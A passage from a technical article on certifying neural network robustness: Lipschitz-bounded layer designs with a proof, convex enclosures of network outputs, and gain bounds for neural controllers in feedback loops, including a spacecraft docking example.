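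A different approach is to write each layer so that the matrix inequality holds whatever the weights are. Xu and Sivaranjani cite several designs with certifiable guarantees, including one by Araujo and colleagues. One such layer is

$$h(x) = x - 2W D^{-1}\phi(W^\top x + b_0), \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j \big|(W^\top W)_{ij}\big|,$$

where $D$ is diagonal, no column of $W$ is zero, and the slopes of $\phi$ lie between 0 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1:

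1. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in the activations. Expanding the square gives $\|\Delta h\|^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2 - 4\Delta z^\top D^{-1} W^\top \Delta x + 4\Delta z^\top D^{-1} W^\top W D^{-1} \Delta z$.
2. By the slope constraints, $\Delta z^\top D^{-1} W^\top \Delta x$ is at least $\Delta z^\top D^{-1}\Delta z$.
3. In each row of $D - W^\top W$, the diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the others, so the matrix is positive semidefinite. The last term in step 1 is therefore at most $4\Delta z^\top D^{-1}\Delta z$.
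4. The last two terms in step 1 together are at most 0, so $\|\Delta h\| \le \|\Delta x\|$.

Ordinary training can then adjust $W$ without enforcing a constraint. A stack of such layers, followed by a final matrix whose stretching factor is at most 1, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Certifying an image then takes a single run of the network. For a Euclidean radius of 24/255, the correct class's score must exceed every other class's score by about 0.133.

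This makes verification easier but training harder, because the network has to reach that lead without being able to amplify differences between images. Even the simple product bound can be useful when training limits the layers' factors, as it did in the SDP-CROWN tests.

### Sets of possible outputs

A margin is one linear function of the outputs. Bounding several such functions over the same inputs gives a flat-sided region that contains every possible output. DeepSDP, the earlier method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, uses quadratic constraints to find such regions. It describes activations by their slopes and ranges, so it isn't limited to the ReLU. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP, the version that bounds Lipschitz constants, to activations without the usual slope limits.

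As an example, let a network have one input $x$ between $-1$ and 1 and the two outputs $z_1 = \max(x, 0)$ and $z_2 = \max(-x, 0)$. The possible outputs form two line segments, from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ and from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The sphere formula for the ReLU relaxation gives

$$z_1 + z_2 \le \tfrac12(x + \|\vec x\|) + \tfrac12(-x + \|\vec x\|) = \|\vec x\| \le 1.$$

Together with $z_1, z_2 \ge 0$, this encloses the outputs in a triangle of area $\tfrac12$, the smallest convex set that contains them. The triangle still includes points that the network never produces, such as $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so a safety proof fails if the forbidden region contains any of them.

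A Lipschitz constant gives a cruder enclosure from a single number. LipSDP's constant for this network is $\sqrt2$, so the outputs lie in a disc centered at the origin with radius $\sqrt2$ and area about 6.3.

### Networks in feedback loops

When a network steers a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which becomes the network's next input. One can enclose the possible states one step at a time, but the error in each enclosure carries over to the next. Another option is to prove something about all future steps at once. Let the state evolve as

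$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k - 0.5\max(x_k, 0),$$

where the second term is the network's correction. Compare two runs whose states differ by $d$ and whose ReLU outputs differ by $u$. At the next step the states differ by $0.9d - 0.5u$, and

$$(0.9d - 0.5u)^2 - d^2 + 0.9\,u(d - u) = -0.19\,d^2 - 0.65\,u^2.$$

The slope constraint makes $u(d - u)$ nonnegative, so the squared difference between the two runs falls by at least 19% at each step and they converge.

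A Lipschitz constant for the ReLU is not enough to prove this, because it limits the size of $u$ but not its sign. If $u$ were $-d$, the difference would grow by a factor of 1.4. Control engineers call the argument that uses only size the small-gain method.

For larger systems, solving a semidefinite program gives the multipliers and a suitable quadratic measure of the difference between states. The full program grows with the number of neurons. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses layer-by-layer elimination to compress most of the network into small matrices that preserve some of the link between its inputs and outputs. The size of the remaining program depends only on the controlled system and the widths of the last two layers.

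They bound the gain, a number that limits how strongly disturbances affect the system. If two runs start from the same state with different disturbances, the total squared difference between their outputs is at most the squared gain times the total squared difference between the disturbances. The table gives the best bound each approach achieved on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

| System | Full program | Compressed program | Small-gain method |
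|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 60 layers of 50 neurons | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| One state, 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Spacecraft docking, two layers of 256 neurons | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

In the docking example, the network adds a correction to a standard linear controller, and each thruster's force may be wrong by up to 5%. The spacecraft follows a linear model of relative motion in two dimensions, so the proof doesn't cover other errors in that model.

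A bounded gain limits how far a disturbance can push the spacecraft from its undisturbed path, but that path could itself lead to a collision, so the bound doesn't prove that the spacecraft docks safely. Wang and colleagues give a related counterexample for systems that change over time, in which all runs converge to one another but never settle at a fixed point.
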